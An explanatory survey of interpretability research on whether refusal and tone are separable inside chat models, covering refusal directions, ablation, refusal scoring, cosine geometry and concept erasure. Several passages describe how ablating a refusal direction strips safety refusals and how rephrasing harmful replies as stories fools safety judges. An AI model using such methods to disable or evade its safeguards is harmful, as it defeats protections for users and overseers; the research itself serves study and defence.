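# Are refusal decisions and output style separable inside language models?

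## How refusal is found and measured inside a model

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions in conversation and to refuse some of them. Style is how a reply reads, apart from what it says and whether it helps. It includes tone, format, length and register, such as formal or casual. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence, and they or their customers retrain the same models to sound warmer, terser or more like a particular character. If refusal and style depend on the same internal signals, changing a model's tone may also change what it refuses.

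A person writing a reply can choose its tone independently of whether to help. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, the reply could be "Blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse it in cold water" or "Oh no, I'm sorry about the shirt! Blot it, bury it in salt, cold rinse, done." Both give the same advice. If a user wants help forging a doctor's prescription, "I cannot assist with forging a prescription, which is a criminal offence" and "Nope, count me out. Faking a prescription is a crime" are both refusals. A model produces both the decision and the tone from one set of internal numbers, and only experiments can show whether one can be changed there without changing the other.

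### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it holds a vector, which is a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation, written h.

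Much research on model internals assumes that a property such as sentiment or harmfulness corresponds to a direction in this space. A direction is a vector r of length 1, and the dot product h·r (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) gives the strength of the property in the activation. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report a cosine of 0.252 between two directions in Gemma-2-9B, which is an angle of about 75 degrees.

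The usual way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts:

d = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests), and r = d / ‖d‖

Two interventions then test whether r matters to behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, and ablation removes the component that lies along it:

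steering: h becomes h + a·r

ablation: h becomes h − (h·r)r

Ablation replaces an activation h with h − (h·r)r, where r is a unit vector. Nothing remains along r afterward, because r·r = 1 and so (h − (h·r)r)·r = h·r − h·r = 0. Ablation removes only what was already there, so it should disturb unrelated text less than steering, which shifts every activation by the same amount whether or not the property was present.

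### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations separately over 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They took these activations from the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate vector.

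They then measured refusal on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions, and chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal of the harmful ones, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless instructions. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to a harmless instruction almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.1. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one close to the output may represent little more than the word "I", which begins many refusals.

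Arditi and colleagues then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and position. In Llama-3 8B, the share of harmful requests that drew a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies rated safe by Llama Guard 2, Meta's open classifier of harmful text, fell from 97% to 15%. Adding d only at the layer it came from made models refuse harmless requests. The effect of ablation varied widely between models. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with each developer's standing instructions in place, the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) after an intervention equivalent to ablation was 78.0% in Qwen 72B and 4.4% in Llama-2 70B.

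*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this recipe, with 450 requests of each kind. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested it on eight models, including some from the newer Qwen3.5 family. Subtracting a model's own direction undid between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusal that inserted text had caused, and adding the direction to the original text raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 0.02, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

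### What else the direction carries

These experiments show that moving activations along r changes how often a model refuses, but they don't show what r represents. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, in the harm they could do, in the model's decision to refuse or answer, and in the wording of the upcoming reply. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, and Arditi and colleagues filtered most exceptions out of their validation and test data. A difference in means between such sets combines all of these differences. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and allow that the vector could represent harm or danger instead. Later work estimates a separate harmfulness direction.

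Base models, which have had no chat training, do not refuse harmful requests. But Arditi and colleagues examined four pairs of base and chat models and found that harmful requests produced activations in the base models, too, that had a high cosine similarity to the chat model's refusal direction. At least part of this direction therefore tracks something about the request, and safety training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that was already present.

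Adding the refusal direction also affects the wording of the response. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous, a reason suited to a harmful request. Khindkar and Povarova found that adding a harmful-minus-neutral direction to requests the model already refused left the refusals in place but changed their vocabulary. Other researchers, including Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, find several distinct refusal directions.

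Different methods can extract different vectors from the same prompts. Khindkar and Povarova estimated a harmful-against-neutral direction from ten prompts of each kind, once as a difference in means and once with a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary separating two sets of points. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.68, so about 46% (0.68 squared) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. With so few points in 3,584 dimensions, a great many boundaries separate the sets perfectly, so a direction should be named only after an intervention has shown what it does.

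Limited early evidence suggests that ablating the refusal direction d preserves style. Arditi and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B's replies to a handful of harmless requests with and without ablation and found them almost indistinguishable. The selection rule partly guaranteed this result by discarding any candidate direction whose ablation changed the opening of harmless replies. Harmless requests also express little of the direction, so ablation has little to remove. Subtracting d raised the model's prediction loss on its own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

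Ablation also changed behaviour other than refusal. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the ablated version went along with it and offered possible motives. Neither reply is a refusal, but they take quite different stances towards the user. These results concern how other behaviour changes when refusal is altered, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether changing the tone alters refusal.

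### Scoring a refusal

Every rate above depends on a rule for deciding which replies are refusals. The oldest rule is a list of phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". That rule misclassifies both casual replies. It counts the helpful answer about the shirt as a refusal because the answer includes an apology, and it counts "Nope, count me out", the reply about the prescription, as compliance.

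A quicker rule needs no full reply. It takes the probabilities p(t) that the model assigns to each possible first token and sums them over a small set R of tokens that usually open a refusal:

P(refusal) = Σ p(t) for t in R, with the score log[P / (1 − P)]

For the Gemma models, R contained only the token "I". The shortcut works because refusals are uniform. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that they tend to open with fixed prefixes and that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply. But the shortcut also makes errors. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) points out that it counts "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses "Here's why I cannot help".

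Arditi and colleagues also used the first-token score to select the refusal direction, so strictly they chose the vector that best controls whether a reply opens like a standard refusal. Two of their results suggest that the vector does more than that. Llama Guard 2's ratings, which are based on the content of the reply, changed along with the phrase counts. The ablated Llama-3 8B could also still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one, so ablation had not simply blocked the words.

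Siu and colleagues select a refusal direction without using the model's output. They add each candidate direction to harmless activations and ablate it from harmful ones. They then pick the candidate that makes the altered harmless activations most like ordinary harmful ones and the altered harmful activations most like ordinary harmless ones, measured by cosine similarity. Steering with the chosen direction worked about as well as steering with directions from earlier methods. So the first-token shortcut did not create the finding, although a direction chosen by matching harmful to harmless activations still mixes harm, the refusal decision and wording.

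Phrase matching agrees more closely with human readers when the replies are more formulaic. *SCANS* (2024) found it close to human judgment for two older models on two sets of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.0% of replies and counted too many replies as refusals.

The worst figures for phrase lists come from ordinary training data. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled 4.2 million instruction-and-reply pairs and found that 81% of the replies flagged by a widely used phrase list were compliant answers, while 94% of the noncompliant replies contained none of its phrases. They counted more than refusals as noncompliant, including replies that say a passage does not contain the answer, so some of the misses are replies the list was not designed to catch. On a sample labelled by people, the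 same list found 4.1% of the noncompliant replies, whereas WildGuard, an open classifier that judges whether a reply answered the request, found 94.1%.

Phrase-list errors closely track style. *sudoLLM* (2025) describes a useful medical answer that a phrase list scores as a refusal because it opens by saying sorry to hear about the user's discomfort. The list in *SafeSteer* (2026) includes "illegal", "unethical" and "not recommended", so it can count a full answer with a caveat as a refusal. The original pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) missed replies with a curly apostrophe. Because a phrase list detects conventional refusal wording, it is a reasonable measure of refusal only when the model keeps to that wording, and experiments on tone are designed to change it.

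Intervening on activations can also make phrase-based refusal scores unreliable. *SCANS* notes that steered models may refuse in more fixed phrases than before, which would make the score more accurate after the intervention and the comparison with the baseline uneven. Khindkar and Povarova found a case where the score became less accurate. After they removed internal features associated with refusing questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, the model mostly deflected instead of formally refusing. A phrase-based score fell from 100% to 35%, but a judge model's rating of compliance, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, too little to distinguish from zero on 20 or fewer prompts.

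Judge models, which read the request and the reply and then classify the outcome, are better at measuring refusal, provided they are set up to classify the right thing. Llama Guard 2 detects harmful content, and *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found only 40.8% agreement between it and human annotators on whether a model had fulfilled a request. The judge's instructions determine whether an answer with caveats counts as a refusal. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the judge is told to count an answer with warnings or disclaimers as compliance. Judges can still mistake hedged answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a validated screen flagged 36.5% of judge-labelled refusals as probably not genuine, and the typical error was an answer surrounded by long hedging.

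A reply's style alone can change a judge model's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a model rewrite 100 replies as stories. Human labels did not change, but the share of harmful replies that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added a stock apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer and asked 11 judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97%, and Command R favoured the version without the apology by a net 49%. A study that changes a model's tone and then counts refusals therefore needs to check its judge against human labels within each tone, because a single agreement figure for the whole dataset can hide an error that varies with tone.

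## What it means for two directions to be separable

Two directions can be separate in one sense and entangled in another. Suppose a researcher has estimated one direction for harmfulness and another for formality at the same layer of a chat model. Four tests bear on whether they are separable, each closer than the last to the practical question of whether changing the tone affects what the model refuses.

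| Test | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|
| Readability | One linear classifier can recover harmfulness from the activations, and another can recover formality |
| Orthogonality | The two directions have a cosine near 0 |
| Erasure | After the researcher removes all linear trace of one property, a classifier can still recover the other |
| Intervention | Steering or ablating one direction leaves the other's behaviour unchanged |

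The tests are ordered by how informative they are about behaviour. Passing a more informative test doesn't guarantee passing a less informative one, because a model can use two features quite independently even when their estimated directions have a large cosine similarity.

### Readability

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a property is present from an activation h. It computes a score c·h + b, where the weights c and the constant b are learned, and predicts that the property is present when the score is above zero. If probes for harmfulness and formality both succeed, the activations carry information about both, but the two probes may rely on the same entries of h. In a dataset where 80% of harmful prompts are formal and 80% of harmless ones are casual, a probe that detects only formality labels harm correctly 80% of the time. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a similar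 example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness too.

A probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong category, even when the model represents the relevant information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Likewise, a model may not use a style category that people find natural, such as "professional".

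### Orthogonality and confounded prompts

Readability says nothing about overlap, so researchers usually go on to compare directions by their cosine. A toy example shows how the choice of prompts can distort the comparison. Suppose a model represents harm along a unit vector u and formality along a unit vector w, with u·w = 0. A harmful prompt adds u to the activation, a formal prompt adds w, and everything else averages out. Now let 80% of the harmful training prompts be formal, but only 20% of the harmless ones. The difference in means is

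d = (u + 0.8w) − 0.2w = u + 0.6w

The estimate u + 0.6w has length √(1 + 0.36) ≈ 1.17, so its cosine with w is 0.6 / 1.17 ≈ 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees. The two features are at right angles in the model, and the apparent overlap comes entirely from the prompts. If the researcher estimates formality from the same prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, the result is w + 0.6u, and the cosine between the two estimates is 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88.

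Interventions with d therefore affect both harm and formality. Steering with d adds 0.6 units of formality for every unit of harm. Ablating it changes the activation of a formal, harmless prompt from w to roughly 0.74w − 0.44u, which removes about a quarter of the prompt's formality. An experimenter who saw refusal and tone change together would have measured a real effect of d, but would be wrong to infer that the model itself links harm to formality. If both sets contain the same share of formal prompts, the w terms cancel and d = u, which is why experiments use matched prompts.

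Confounding can also hide a real overlap. Suppose the refusal direction u and the formality direction w are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, and 20% of the harmful prompts are formal, compared with 80% of the harmless ones. The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is then d = u − 0.6w. Since d·w = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, d is orthogonal to w even though u is not.

Even when two directions are estimated perfectly, their orthogonality does not determine how often the two properties occur together. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that an activation's components along two orthogonal vectors can be statistically dependent. This happens in the toy example, where harm and formality have a correlation of 0.6 across the prompts.

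### How small is a small cosine?

A first way to judge a cosine is to compare it with the cosines between random vectors. Take one random unit vector in n dimensions as the first coordinate axis. Its cosine with a second random unit vector is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) also gives 1/n for the spread of such dot products. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for an open model's residual stream, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from zero. The cosine of 0.252 that Khindkar and Povarova measured in Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, is about 15 standard deviations from zero.

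This standard is too lenient towards claims of a relationship, because it wrongly assumes that activations spread evenly over all dimensions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that a few dominant directions strongly influence the cosines between language-model activations. If a model's activations varied equally along 100 of the 4,096 dimensions and hardly at all along the rest, directions estimated from arbitrary splits of the prompts would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1, and a value of 0.2 would be unremarkable. A researcher can estimate a fairer floor from the activations themselves by repeatedly shuffling the labels, re-estimating the directions and recording how large the cosines get.

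A cosine between two directions should also be compared with a ceiling, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, which is rarely 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measures this ceiling for emotions in a speech model by building each direction twice, from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The cosine was 0.65 between the two estimates of "angry" and 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise", so the method could barely tell the two emotions apart. If the ceiling were 1, the same 0.60 would suggest only partial overlap. The speakers were also a confound, like the one in the toy example. When all the directions came from the same ten voices, shared speaker identity accounted for roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions.

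### Why raw cosines depend on coordinates

A deeper problem remains even with better prompts and baselines, because training need not give angles any meaning. Park and colleagues show this for the last step of a language model. After a context x, the model gives the next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector for the word. If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ(x), for any invertible matrix A, all the dot products λ(x)·γ(y) stay the same, and so do the probabilities, but the angles between word vectors can change. For example, a matrix that leaves (1, 0) alone and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the cosine between those two vectors from 0 to 0.71. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it does not favor either version.

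Cain made such a change in small trained image classifiers. In a handwritten-digit network, the change shifted the cosines between activations by 0.13 on average and altered about 28% of nearest neighbours, but every prediction stayed the same.

Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve all cosines. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which quantities each kind of change preserves, and their analysis also limits the objection. For example, the vectors that attention layers compare can be transformed in well-known ways that leave the residual stream unchanged, so these transformations give no reason to doubt cosines measured there. An angle in the residual stream is a fact about one trained model. A researcher would have to show that it stays stable across training runs before treating it as a fact about how models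 organise harm and style.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish probes from steering vectors, which researchers often compare as though they were the same kind of object. When a change of coordinates maps activations h to Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but probe weights c become (Aᵀ)⁻¹c. This can change their cosine but not their dot product c·v. Steering by av shifts the probe's score by a(c·v) in any coordinates, so the dot product is a sounder check than the cosine of whether steering towards formality moves a harmfulness probe's score at the same layer.

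Park and colleagues propose to choose the coordinates by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which every causally separable pair is orthogonal. To find one, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are unrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Their formula is

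⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to an ordinary dot product after whitening, a transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction and no correlations. The assumption fits a whole family of inner products, and this is the simplest member.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Moving the final activation along the male-to-female direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

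The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it appears. Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The theory also covers only the final layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues deliberately take their refusal direction from earlier ones. The invariance argument is sound and is a good reason to distrust a raw cosine, but nobody can yet compute a "correct" cosine between refusal and style at a middle layer.

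### Erasing one property and keeping the other

Erasure is a more concrete test of separability than the angle between two directions. The researcher removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect one property, then checks whether a classifier can still recover the other.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) remove an unwanted property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove the direction the classifier used, and repeat on what remains until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Since later layers of a language model are nonlinear, they may also be able to use information that no linear classifier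 can find.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear erasure succeeds, meaning that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy loss that is standard in training.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. Under a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. If the class means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than if every activation were the same point, where it can only make a constant guess. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to a constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss, so some linear classifier does better.

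The guarantee concerns loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still tend to rank one class above the other when their means are equal. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0, three-quarters of harmful prompts score 1, and the rest score −3. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one 75% of the time.

The two class means differ by exactly d, so ablating d makes them equal. By the theorem, this single projection is enough to hide the classes from linear classifiers at that layer and for that set of prompts. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection of this kind hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

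LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the activations in mean squared distance:

h becomes h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, S whitens the activations, P projects onto the directions that carry the property after whitening, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes there is only one such direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and is invertible, the formula reduces to

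h becomes h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

Ablation also subtracts a multiple of d, but it uses dᵀh / dᵀd as the multiplier, which ignores the correlations between features that LEACE takes into account. In the toy example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and no other variation, Σ⁻¹d points along u. The amount LEACE subtracts therefore depends only on harm, even though d mixes harm with formality. LEACE subtracts half of d from each harmful prompt and adds half of d to each harmless one.

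After this erasure, formal prompts have a formality of 0.7 if harmful and 1.3 if harmless, while casual prompts have −0.3 if harmful and 0.3 if harmless. A threshold at 0.5 still separates formal from casual prompts perfectly. Harm and formality therefore pass the erasure test, even though the estimated harm direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the formality direction.

In the same set of numbers, harmful formal prompts sit at 0.7 and harmless ones at 1.3, so a classifier that sees only formal prompts can tell them apart perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but detectable among the nurses' biographies. Anyone who erases harmfulness therefore needs to check for it within each style as well as overall.

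In real data, erasing one property can have little effect on another. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model from Google, until linear classifiers could recover it no better than chance. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Some loss is unsurprising where gender and profession correlate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses a variant called SPLINCE, which erases one property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label of another.

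A method that removes more dimensions than necessary can make two properties look more entangled than they are. To remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. If removing 360 dimensions damages some other ability, the researcher can't tell whether that ability depended on part of speech or on other information in those dimensions.

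Being able to read a property from a layer also doesn't show that the model uses it there. Linear probes recover part of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but when Belrose and colleagues erased it one layer at a time, the model's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11.

### Intervening on one and measuring the other

Two features can pass the readability, orthogonality and erasure tests and still interact in behaviour. Suppose harm and persona lie along orthogonal unit vectors, and a later layer computes

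refusal = max(0, harm − persona)

A request with harm = 1 gets a refusal score of 1 when persona is 0, 0.5 when persona is 0.5, and 0 when persona is 1. Yet a probe can read each feature, their cosine is 0, and erasing persona leaves harm intact. The interaction arises in the later layer, which gives harm a weight of +1 and persona a weight of −1. The angle between the features doesn't limit those weights. Even without the max, the refusal score would depend on both features.

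Because of the max, a harmless request (harm = 0) scores 0 at all three persona values, so an experiment that used only harmless requests at those values would not reveal the interaction. Setting persona to −1 instead gives the same request a refusal score of 1, which is over-refusal. An intervention test therefore has to cover harmful and harmless requests, with both positive and negative steering.

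The influence can also run one way. If refusal depends on both harm and persona but tone depends only on persona, steering persona changes refusal, while steering harm doesn't change tone. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) documents such asymmetries in real models, including pairs of behaviours where steering the first increases the second but steering the second decreases the first. Raw cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that a style vector is safe to use.

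Other recent work measures geometry and influence separately. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the cosine between two behaviours' directions and how far steering one behaviour changes the other. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removes from one behaviour's steering vector any component along the other's. The altered vector still produced its own behaviour and could still induce the other, so overlap between the directions did not fully account for the side effect. For the same reason, the measured cosines between persona and refusal directions do not settle whether steering one behaviour changes the other.

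Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, traced how orthogonal directions affect each other inside a model. They used optimisation to find a second refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means one. At any single layer, ablating one of two orthogonal directions leaves the component along the other unchanged. But when they followed both directions through all layers on 128 harmful instructions, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between compute new values from the ablated activations.

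This led them to a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, λ) is the same with and without ablation of μ, and cos(h, μ) is the same with and without ablation of λ

The criterion detects indirect effects that a comparison of the two vectors misses, but it measures how strongly activations express a direction, not what the model writes. In the second toy example, the harm and persona directions could satisfy the criterion almost exactly if the later layer wrote the refusal score along a third direction. The criterion also covers only ablation, so two directions that satisfy it might still interact under steering.

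Wollschläger and colleagues added the criterion to their optimisation and found several refusal directions nearly independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect shrank as they found more directions. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests that the directions act on partly different mechanisms.

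They also found whole regions of refusal directions. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors b₁ to bₖ are orthogonal and the optimisation seeks a set for which every direction in the cone controls refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative because a reversed vector would work against the others. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and within the Qwen family this happened faster in smaller models.

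When refusal occupies a cone, a style direction passes the orthogonality test only if it is orthogonal to every direction in the cone. A style direction orthogonal to b₁ may coincide with b₂, and steering along it would then change refusal directly. Comparing style with a single refusal direction, usually the difference in means, therefore checks only one of the directions through which style could affect refusal.

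## Tone and register as directions, from text style transfer to steering

Researchers tried to separate style from content well before today's chat models. In text style transfer, a model rewrites a sentence in a different style while keeping its meaning, such as by making a casual message formal. Most early methods assumed that the model needed a disentangled representation, one that encodes content without style. Researchers were therefore testing a claim much like the one about refusal and tone, that a property can be removed from a vector while the rest stays intact.

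### Splitting a sentence vector in two

John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then reconstructs the input from it. Their encoder turns a sentence from a review into 136 numbers, split into a style part s of 8 numbers and a content part c of 128. Style here means positive or negative sentiment, which is labeled for every training sentence.

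Dividing a vector doesn't by itself put different information in each part. The training loss has to do that:

L = L_rec + 10·L_s + 3·L_c − H_s − 0.03·H_c

L_rec is the reconstruction error. L_s is the error of a classifier that predicts sentiment from s, and L_c is the error of one that predicts the sentence's words from c, ignoring sentiment words and function words such as "the". Lowering these errors puts sentiment into s and topic into c.

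The H terms discourage the encoder from putting sentiment information in c or word information in s. A separate classifier, called an adversary, learns to predict sentiment from c. H_s is the entropy of its predictions, which is highest when it gives each label a probability of 50%. A second adversary learns to predict words from s, and H_c is the entropy of its predictions. Training alternates between improving the adversaries and changing the encoder to make their predictions less certain.

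To change a sentence's sentiment, John and colleagues keep its content vector c, replace its style vector s with the average s of sentences that have the target sentiment, and decode the result. On Yelp reviews, a separate classifier labelled 93.4% of the rewritten sentences with the target sentiment. But sentiment, like much of what this literature calls style, is partly content. For example, the model changed "the waitresses are friendly and helpful" to "the waitresses are rude and are lazy", which makes a different claim about the waitresses.

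Some sentiment also stayed in the content part. Classifiers trained on c alone predicted sentiment with 66–70% accuracy on Yelp, where always guessing the more common label scores 60%. John and colleagues call this slightly better than guessing. On Amazon reviews, the classifiers scored 68–69%, compared with 51% for guessing. That improvement is more than half of what the full vector gave.

### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

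Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested another adversarially trained model of this kind. As they increased the weight on the adversarial loss, the adversary's accuracy at predicting sentiment fell from 89.5% to 51.9%, close to chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on its output. The new classifier reached 85.2% at the highest adversarial weight, compared with 93.8% with no adversarial loss. At an intermediate weight, the adversary scored 57.6% and the new classifier 94.5%.

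A likely reason is that the encoder only has to fool one adversary, which is still learning while the encoder changes. A new classifier is trained after the encoder has stopped changing. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a property is present if any classifier recovers it, but that a failure may only mean the classifier was too weak or poorly trained.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar gap for attributes of a tweet's author. In one experiment, they trained an encoder to predict a tweet's sentiment while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, which the dataset infers from dialect and location. The labels were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The adversary scored 49.0%, but a new classifier trained on the same tweets reached 56.0%. Across four pairings of task and attribute, adversarial training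 removed only some of the information, with new classifiers scoring 56–63%, compared with 59–72% without an adversary. Using five adversaries lowered the new classifier's score from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

Subramanian and colleagues also showed that a model can control an attribute of a sentence without representing it separately. They dropped the adversary and trained a model to rewrite a sentence with new attributes and then recover the original from the rewrite. The decoder learned to overwrite the old attribute even when the encoder's vector still contained it, and the rewrites were better than those of earlier methods. So the ability to change a model's tone isn't evidence that the model represents tone separately.

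### Separation needs labels or assumptions

With only the reconstruction loss, John and colleagues' method of swapping s changed the sentiment just 10.6% of the time. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general result that helps explain why labels matter. Suppose independent factors z₁, …, z_d generate the data, with d of at least 2. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z:

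∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

For example, let tone t and topic k be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

a = (t + k)/√2 and b = (t − k)/√2

Then a and b are also independent standard normal variables. A process that converts a and b back to t and k and then writes sentences will produce exactly the same sentences as one that starts from t and k, so no amount of unlabelled text can show which pair is the "real" one. If a model learns a and b, changing only the tone changes both of its factors.

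Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because the theorem covers arbitrary data with independent factors, and real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. But the method must contain an assumption about that structure, or someone must supply labels. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

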